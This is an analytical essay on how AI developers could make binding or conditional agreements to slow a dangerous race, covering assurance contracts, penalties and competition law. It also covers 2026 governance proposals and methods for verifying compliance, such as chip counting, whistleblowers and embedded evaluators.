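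These clauses limit how much a cautious company can lose, which makes it more willing to commit at all. But a single reckless developer could then give all the others grounds to lower their safeguards. As with Anthropic's pledge, each company judges whether its own conditions have been met.

### OpenAI restricts a release

OpenAI's framework affected a major release, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, which meant it needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI released it two days later with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses could use it at first, so that they could fix weaknesses in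 their software.

Semafor noted that Anthropic had earlier restricted the release of its Mythos model in a similar way, so rivals seem willing to copy a form of caution that still lets them sell their systems. But there was no sign of a slower pace. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 within hours of OpenAI's announcement about the Critical rating, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The stronger safeguards gave a rival racing purely out of fear no reason to slow down, because the model still came out two days after the announcement.

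## How would a binding or conditional agreement work?

Promises like Anthropic's, which take effect only after every rival has acted, could leave all the developers waiting for each other. An assurance contract avoids this problem. Each developer signs a promise to hold back, but the promise binds nobody until enough named developers have signed. Crowdfunding sites work the same way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those gases.

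### Why signing is safe

In the stag hunt described at the start, where building lowers a developer's payoff by 4 and a lead adds 0.5, a developer that simply holds back risks losing 10 if its rival builds.

Signing an assurance contract carries no such risk. If both developers sign, both must hold back, and each gets 0. If the rival refuses, the contract never takes effect, and the developer is still free to build. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better by 4 if the rival signs and the two would otherwise have raced. Even if signing cost 0.1 in legal fees, it would be worthwhile for a developer that thought its rival had more than a 2.5% chance of signing.

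Dominant types have reason to sign too. In Baliga and Sjöström's example, everyone races if there is no agreement. A dominant type with a cost of 0.3 would do best by building alone, for a gain of 0.2. But it can't get that by refusing to sign, because its rival would then build too. So it must choose between −0.3 in a race and 0 under the contract. With cheap talk, neither side built in 41% of cases, and a binding promise by one developer raised that to 86%. An enforceable assurance contract would raise it to 100% without anyone having to identify the dominant types.

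A developer that prefers a race to joint restraint won't sign the contract unless others offer it something in return. It might prefer a race if it thinks the danger is small and expects to win, or if losing wouldn't hurt it much.

### How large the penalty has to be

A signature matters only if breaking the contract carries a penalty. In the stag hunt, a developer that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff 6 higher by building, so only a penalty above 6 makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. Smaller penalties still help, because a developer must then be more suspicious of its rival before it would build.

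| Penalty for building | Stag hunt (lead worth 0.5): builds if the chance of the rival building is above | Prisoner's dilemma (lead worth 5): builds if that chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | Always builds |
| 2 | 58% | 20% |
| 4 | 79% | 60% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that every breach comes to light. If only half did, the penalty would have to be above 12.

It also matters who receives the penalty. Suppose a developer that cheats must pay 7. If the money goes to the government, a developer that keeps its word while its rival cheats still ends up at −10. If the money goes to the honest developer instead, it ends up at −3. Holding back is best in both cases, but compensation also reduces the loss to a developer whose rival cheats.

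### "I stop if you stop if I stop"

Conditional promises can be circular. Suppose two developers each promise to stop if the other stops. Both keep their promises if both stop, but also if both carry on, so the promises alone don't settle what happens. Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If one developer promises to match its rival's choice, and the rival promises to make the opposite choice, they can't both keep their promises.

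Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet found a solution in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). In their model, a player's promise depends on what the other player has promised, not on what the other player does. Each player picks a commitment device from a list that both know in advance. A device specifies an action for every device that the rival might pick. Two AI developers could make commitments of this kind.

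1. The list includes a device called Pact, whose rule is to hold back if the rival has also picked Pact and to build otherwise. Developers may also pick no device and stay free.
2. If both pick Pact, each device responds to the name of the other, and both developers hold back. Neither has to predict what the other will do.
3. If one developer picks anything else, its rival's device makes the rival build. The best that the first developer can then get is −4, so it does better to pick Pact and get 0.

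A binding or conditional agreement works in the prisoner's dilemma as well as the stag hunt, because a developer can no longer build while its rival holds back.

The theorem shows that, in any two-player game, such devices can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if the other did its worst. Here the worst a rival can do is build, which leaves a developer with a payoff of −4. So any outcome, or lottery over outcomes, can be an equilibrium if each developer expects at least −4.

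Conditional commitments can support joint restraint, but they can also support the race itself and some very unequal deals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developers could agree on a lottery that gives one of them a 40% chance of building alone and otherwise has both hold back. The favoured developer's expected payoff would be 0.4 and its rival's would be −4, which is no better for the rival than a race. Conditional commitments solve the problem of trust, but the developers still have to bargain over which agreement to make. Each side must also be able to see the other's commitment device and be sure that it can't change.

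### Letting developers stay outside

A government could punish everyone who develops AI unsafely instead of asking developers to sign voluntary commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches. Its model uses the same speeds and payoffs per round as the race that Fernández Domingos and Han later ran with volunteers, but the modelled race lasts 100 rounds on average, and the prize is worth 10,000, or 100 per round.

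In this model, 100 developers meet in pairs, each using one of five strategies. They tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best responses.

| Strategy | Signs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing signatory | Yes | Plays safe if its partner signs, unsafe otherwise, and punishes partners that sign and cheat |
| Non-punishing signatory | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
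| Cheat | Yes | Always plays unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always plays unsafe |
| Unconditionally safe | No | Always plays safe |

The results depend on the risk of disaster for a developer that never takes precautions. Below about 33%, everyone is better off if all play unsafe. Above about 78%, safe play spreads by itself. In between, safe play is better for everyone, but unsafe play spreads. The payoffs in this middle zone form a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67% and a stag hunt above that.

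At a risk of 60%, two safe developers average 51 points each per round, and two unsafe ones average about 31. An unsafe developer averages 61 against a safe rival, so unsafe play spreads when developers can't sign an agreement. Signatories remove this advantage by playing safe with each other and punishing everyone else with unsafe play. These punishing signatories spread because they get 51 each when they meet, minus any points deducted for signing, while an open risk-taker gets about 31 against them.

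At a risk of 10%, two unsafe developers average 69 points each, so developers who openly take the risk become more common instead. Nobody punishes them, because they made no promise. Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it made a promise, works badly at this level of risk. If the punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher's own score, most developers play safe even though all would gain by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

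Voluntary commitments work better than blanket punishment in two situations: when the risk is low and punishment is powerful, and when the risk is moderate and punishment is weak or burdensome to carry out. When the risk is 75% or more, safe play dominates under either system. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

Commitments still need an effective punishment. In this model, punishing slows both sides down. When punishment is efficient, a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher overtakes the cheat. When it is inefficient, the punisher's speed falls to zero while the cheat continues at 0.5, so some cheats survive.

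The case for leaving risk-takers alone assumes that a disaster hurts only those who took the risk, which is hard to accept for advanced AI. If the disaster also did as much harm to others as the winnings it destroyed, the risk below which unsafe play is best for everyone would fall from 33% to 17%. If the harm to others were nine times the destroyed winnings, the limit would be about 3%. The main lesson for a stag hunt is that signatories should make their restraint conditional on the other side signing.

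### Agreements that enforce themselves

Countries have no court that can make them pay a penalty, and companies may not have one either if their agreement is illegal. Both can still punish a cheat by ending their own restraint. The threat of punishment isn't necessary in a simple stag hunt, but it can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Each plans to hold back until the other builds, and then to build in every later round. Compared with continuing to hold back, a developer that cheats gains 1 immediately and then loses 4 in each later round. There are nine later rounds on average, so the expected net loss from cheating is 35.

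Now suppose that cheating might bring a decisive lead, which is worth a further 50 and leaves the rival unable to compete. Such a lead adds to the gain from cheating and also removes the punishment, as conquest does in Fearon's model. Cheating is the better choice if the chance of a decisive lead is above about 41%.

Retaliation can fail even without a decisive lead if the race is short and the prize is large. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added a strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Adding this strategy did not change how safely developers behaved, because a developer using it falls half a step behind at the start, which is enough to lose the whole prize.

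*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a bargain that could preserve the threat of retaliation. The leading country shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The bargain is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only 9 have done so, although critics argue that this help has also spread weapons technology.

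Paying the laggard in money wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once the laggard could no longer catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it wouldn't agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the agreement. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even when neither side can observe the other perfectly.

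Whether the leader and the laggard can make a deal depends heavily on the size of the gap between them. If winning is very valuable, a deal may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind can't threaten to resume the race, so the leader doesn't need a deal. If small advances in AI bring little benefit, however, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without a deal.

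American policy is moving in nearly the opposite direction. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants stricter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, which it thinks could extend the American lead over China from about 8 months to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. That may be true, but by Stafford and Trager's reasoning, a longer lead would also make China less able to punish the United States for breaking an agreement, and so give China less reason to trust one.

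### Who signs and when the agreement starts

If a contract among five developers needs all five signatures, each developer has a veto. If each is 90% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all five sign is 59%, and the chance that at least four sign is 92%. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the danger of requiring every party to agree. It opened for signature in 1996 but needs 44 named states to ratify it, and it has never taken effect because several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

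If an agreement needed only four of five developers to sign, it could work in a stag hunt, where the fifth would hold back voluntarily once the others were bound. In a prisoner's dilemma, the fifth would stay out and build. Each signatory would then lose 10, compared with 4 in a race, so the other four would refuse to sign. A unanimity rule removes the temptation to stay out, because a developer that refuses gets a race instead of a lead. The agreement should therefore require the signature of every developer that could harm the signatories more by racing alone than a general race would. Small or distant competitors can stay outside at first.

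How long an agreement can safely leave some developers out depends on how far behind the frontier they are. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years. An agreement meant to last longer must give outsiders a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, and an AI agreement could similarly restrict access to advanced chips.

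An agreement can also come into force early but restrain nobody until AI reaches a certain level. For example, *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes an agreement under which a developer whose model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before going further. Such an agreement may be easier to negotiate, because developers that disagree about whether AI will reach that level can still agree on what to do if it does. In September 2026, 20 countries at the United Nations called on states to explore a related idea, an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

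### How it ends and what cheats lose

A fixed end date gives developers a reason to prepare for a race on the day after. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can also undo an agreement from the start if retaliation is the only enforcement. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone builds then. Since everyone will build in the last round anyway, the threat of retaliation no longer deters building in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An agreement avoids this if it renews automatically until its members decide that the danger has passed.

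Members also need a way out, since few would sign a contract that bound them while an outsider overtook them. A notice period makes exit less dangerous. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that can leave overnight gains 1 by building while the others are still holding back. If it must give enough notice for the others to restart, they all build together and it gets −4 instead. Then only a developer that prefers a race to joint restraint benefits from leaving. The notice period must be at least as long as the slowest important member needs to restart.

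The simplest penalty for cheating is the loss of a deposit held by an outsider, which works even if the cheat later goes bankrupt. But in the stag hunt, the deposit would have to be above 6, or more than one and a half times the cost of building. Companies that invest tens of billions of dollars in a single quarter would have to tie up an enormous sum.

Under liability rules, a developer pays only after its system causes harm. These rules need no deposit, but they work poorly against the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage. They also don't penalize a developer that breaks the agreement and wins the race without an accident.

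Taking away a cheat's computing power slows the cheat down, which reduces what the others lose by being left behind. If it cut that loss from 10 to 6, a further penalty above 2 would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. But a developer that owns its data centres could refuse to give up computing power unless a government enforced the penalty or controlled the supply of chips.

### What competition law allows

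An agreement among rivals to hold back may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Holland & Knight warn that a court could put a pacing agreement in that category, and that a concern for safety would then probably not make it legal. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so the penalty clause that an assurance contract depends on might be unenforceable.

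The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. A promise to slow down together would end a race, but it is also the riskiest kind of agreement. A joint investment in safety research is much safer if each company still sets its own timetable. Each company may also slow down by itself. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to guidance from 2014 under which companies can share technical information about cyberattacks, and argues that sharing details of model weaknesses, incidents and defences would be similar. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are riskier.

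According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for joint work on safety, and reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

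Competition officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, but offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern. Mondaq reports that his department was considering new guidance.

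Guidance would help only partly, because it can describe which cases the agencies would bring but can't stop private lawsuits. By 21 September, nine days after the four executives' statements, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The government also withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

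The question of an antitrust exemption was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed one. Ferguson's worry is reasonable, because a contract that ended a dangerous race could also be used to end useful competition. A law that limited every developer would avoid much of the legal problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. Amodei proposed a federal law of this kind in November. Such a law could still favour large companies, but newcomers would at least have a say in the debate over it.

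### Three texts from 2026

Three texts show how far actual proposals are from an assurance contract: a draft treaty, recommendations to the American government, and a declaration that governments and companies have signed.

| | Draft treaty on superintelligence | IFP's pacing proposal | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A coalition led by the United States and China | The American government and AI companies, with parallel talks with China | Six countries and ten companies |
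| What it limits | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The riskiest uses of AI to automate AI research | Nothing directly |
| When limits apply | From the start | When AI research passes risk thresholds that experts have yet to set | Never |
| Pressure to comply | Inspections, legal bans, and sanctions if needed | Incentives to move resources to other work | None specified |

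The draft treaty is the strictest. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, presented it at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban new training at a scale companies have already reached.

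Under the treaty, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Limits on computing power alone wouldn't work for long, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of calculations. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

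The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that together they could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join, so the main task would be getting these two to agree. But the treaty would require the United States to give up its technological lead. The treaty's supporters acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist, and the Trump administration's position at the United Nations confirms this. The supporters suggest building up to the full treaty in stages, which would let each side see the other keep smaller promises first.

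IFP's proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Under the proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work out thresholds for unacceptable risk. If AI research passed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging companies to move staff and computers to safety research, protecting society, or selling and applying the AI they already had.

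That last option is useful in a stag hunt because a company that keeps earning money from its existing systems loses less when it holds back and a rival pulls ahead. If that loss fell from 10 to 7, a developer would hold back until it saw a 54% chance of its rival building, up from 37%. The penalty needed to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does would fall from 6 to 3.

But IFP does not ask anyone to commit to the plan yet. It recommends that the government and companies prepare guidelines, which they would not have to follow exactly. This makes sense if the size of the danger is still unclear, but a rival can't rely on guidelines that bind nobody. IFP thinks the United States could already enforce limits at home through the courts, though this might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. It also recommends legal protection for companies that cooperate,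 but only for sharing information about threats, such as attempts to copy American models, and not for a joint slowdown.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security sets no limits. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the ten companies that joined them. The developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build in ways to shut their systems down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories also agreed to publish test results in a common format and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents.

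These promises could help developers learn what their rivals are doing, but they don't require anyone to hold back. The declaration has no deadlines or common risk limits, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. A developer that feared any of them would have little reason to slow down because of the declaration.

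Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Those meetings include the leading American developers, so they would be a natural place to draft an assurance contract if competition law allowed it and the companies could agree on a limit.

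## What must verification detect, and can it?

Developers that sign a contract to hold back still need to check whether the others are keeping it. Fairly crude checks may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, checks help only if a developer that fails them faces consequences.

### How accurate the checks have to be

In the stag hunt described at the start, a developer builds if it sees more than a 37% chance that its rival will. Suppose it puts that chance at 50%, but can send inspectors to the rival before it decides. If the rival is building, the inspectors have a 60% chance of catching it, and they never accuse a rival that isn't. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is building falls to 29%, so the developer holds back. A 42% chance of catching the rival would be just enough. If the developer had started 80% sure that its rival was building, the inspectors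 would need an 85% chance of catching it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where a lead is worth 5, the same inspectors don't deter cheating by themselves, because building while the rival holds back still gains 1. But if the rival resumes building when it detects cheating in time, a developer that is caught loses 4 instead. Cheating then loses on average if the chance of detection is above 20%. If the rival would find out too late to catch up, the penalty must come from elsewhere, and a fine of 2 deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

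False alarms matter too, because in a stag hunt a single wrongful accusation can restart the race if the other side believes it. Inspectors with a 2% chance each month of wrongly accusing an honest developer have a 22% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

### Who lets the inspectors in

A developer can also refuse to admit inspectors. Baliga and Sjöström study such refusals in *The Hobbesian Trap* through the case of a major power that may attack a smaller country.

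1. The smaller country decides how much to invest in weapons of mass destruction. The major power sees the investment, which determines the chance that the programme succeeds.
2. The smaller country learns whether it has succeeded, but the major power does not.
3. The smaller country can reveal the truth, either by displaying its weapons or by admitting inspectors who confirm that it has none. It cannot fake either kind of proof.
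4. The major power decides whether to attack.

Both fearful and greedy major powers learn whether a country is armed from what it chooses to reveal. A fearful power would rather live in peace and attacks only to remove a threat. An unarmed country facing one gains by letting inspectors in, so the power infers that a country that refuses is armed. A greedy power wants the country's resources and is more likely to attack if the country can't defend itself. An armed country facing one gains by displaying its weapons, so the power infers that a country that displays none is unarmed.

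Secrecy helps the smaller country only if it doesn't know which kind of power it faces. Suppose a greedy power attacks if the chance that the country is armed is below 30%, and a fearful one attacks if that chance is above 60%. A country that invests just enough for a 30% chance, and then refuses inspectors, is safe from both. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Saddam Hussein may have wanted this ambiguity, since he hid the truth both in the early 1990s, when Iraq had such weapons, and in the late 1990s, when it did not.

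Compulsory inspections would remove this protection, because a fearful major power attacks if inspectors find weapons and a greedy one attacks if they don't. If the major power has a 60% chance of being fearful and a 40% chance of being greedy, the chance of an attack rises from zero to 46%. A country that thought the major power was more likely to be greedy than fearful might also respond by arming more heavily.

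In an AI race, the nearest equivalent of an attack is a rival's decision to sprint. A developer that pauses should welcome inspectors if it thinks its rivals are racing out of fear, but it has reason to hide the pause if it suspects a rival is waiting for a chance to pull ahead. Refusing inspection is therefore not proof of cheating, and inspections are safer alongside a contract that stops rivals from exploiting what they learn. The model also assumes that inspectors never mistakenly report an armed country as unarmed, and nobody can yet promise equally reliable inspections for AI.

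### What inspectors would look for

A developer could break a promise to slow down by training a large model, by using its computers to automate research, or by finding better algorithms. It could also do any of these at a secret site.

| Activity | Main ways to detect it | Likely detection lag | Maturity in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run at a known site | Chip records, network monitors, power meters | Days or weeks with equipment in place, otherwise often months | Most equipment unbuilt or untested |
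| Automated research | Activity logs, evaluators inside companies | Weeks or months | Early trials, with no agreed limit to check |
| Algorithmic progress | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | Months | One detailed investigation, at Anthropic |
| Undeclared site | Satellites, chip records, intelligence, whistleblowers | Months or years | Usable now, but of unknown reliability |

These lags are rough estimates, since there are few real cases to measure.

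### Counting chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) recommends focusing verification on computer chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but developers also need large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects. The Oxford-led team judged that countries could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. The team made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

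*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer has described its declared computing accurately, and that there is no large-scale undeclared computing. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

One of their methods relies on power meters and other sensors, and works roughly as follows.

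1. The developer declares what its chips have been doing.
2. Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work on a small group of computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
3. They estimate how much computing all the declared work needed.
4. They compare this with the amount that the sensors suggest the data centre actually did.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and its power use suggests that all of them ran for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for only 60 million, the missing 12 million chip-hours are a large enough gap to investigate, because they equal nearly 17,000 chips running for the whole month.

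Inspectors could place devices on the cables between chips to record the data passing through, or use security features inside the chips to log their activity. The chip features could give the most accurate record, but each side would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and developers might have to replace insecure chips. Some external devices would work with existing chips.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar problems for longer. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools with what AI inspectors would need.

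Most of this literature is about rival countries. Checks between American companies could be simpler, because one government could order them all to admit the same inspectors.

### Progress that chip counts miss

An investigation at Anthropic shows why counting the chips used for training isn't enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

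METR attributed about 80% of the doubling in the pace of progress to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An inspector who checked only whether training runs were growing faster than before would therefore have missed the speed-up.

Someone watching only the company's released models could have missed the speed-up too, because it doesn't show clearly in those models alone, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three of the models METR examined were unreleased. They finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR published its findings on 5 November, so the public learned of the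 July model three to four months after it was finished, while evaluators inside the company could have known within weeks.

Companies' own reports are a poor substitute for verification. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey that had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR later concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

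A limit on automated research would be harder to check than a limit on training. An AI system that designs experiments may run on the same chips as one that answers customers' questions, so inspectors would need to know what each system was working on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that AI systems used to develop algorithms keep logs for a trusted inspector. This could work at known sites if the developer couldn't edit the logs. The logs wouldn't record an idea that a researcher had without a computer, though the researcher would usually need chips to test it.

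### Hidden sites and people who talk

Inspectors can't meter a data centre they don't know exists. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides methods into those that need little or no access to a suspected country, such as satellite images, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules about hardware. Satellite images can show a large building and its power supply, often before any training starts, but not what the chips inside are doing. Small sites are also easier to disguise. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement. Records of where new chips go after they leave the factory would help inspectors decide where to look.

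Secret projects also need staff, any of whom might report them. Scher and colleagues list unmonitored training runs, undeclared groups of chips, diverted hardware and banned research among the violations that whistleblowers could expose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and estimates that countries could set them up in less than a year. It suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers.

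The chance that someone reports a secret training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance with 200 people falls to 33%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues in a secret project may share the same loyalties.

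Recent events at OpenAI suggest how such fear could arise. In October 2026, the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

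Several imperfect verification methods can combine into a reliable one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: chip features, two types of external device, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer caught 30% of violations and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch 88%. That would reassure even the developer that was initially 80% sure its rival was building. However, the failures may be related, since a government that controls the staff may also be able to tamper with the devices.

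### Evaluators inside the companies

Access for outside evaluators was the most concrete part of the September promises. Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Outsiders had already been given some access in February and March, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

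Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, drew criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The access was separate from METR's investigation of the pace of progress. OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

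| | METR at Anthropic | The four pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Selected models, data and staff, but not the company's Slack |
| Length | Amodei promised lasting access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Mainly misbehaviour by models, and safeguards against it |
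| Publication | Anthropic can't block it, but can remove narrow categories of information | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence |

Anthropic has largely done what it promised, at least for one evaluator, but OpenAI has not yet. None of OpenAI's pilots tests whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and the three dismissed employees regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. The pilots may still produce useful research, and OpenAI could expand them.

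These evaluators mostly study whether models are safe, but a company deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down. The companies haven't agreed on a limit, so evaluators can't certify that anyone is complying with one. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent auditing remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they make firm, public commitments.

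### Does inspection reveal too much?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors must see enough to prove that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy defeat it. If every inspection thorough enough to prove compliance is also dangerous in this way, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one. They found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

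Inspection poses a commercial risk to AI companies, because an inspector who sees how one company has improved its models could pass the method on to a rival. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

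That compromise only eases the dilemma. Rivals can see METR's conclusions but not the secrets it saw, so they have to trust its judgement. This may be enough for American companies that already work with METR, but it is less likely to satisfy China, which would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit.

Harack and colleagues propose a special data centre whose hardware both sides inspect and approve. A developer could submit confidential records to it, and its computers would report only whether the records complied with the agreed rule. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools of this kind could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Such a data centre is still a proposal, and both sides would also need to know that the records were complete.

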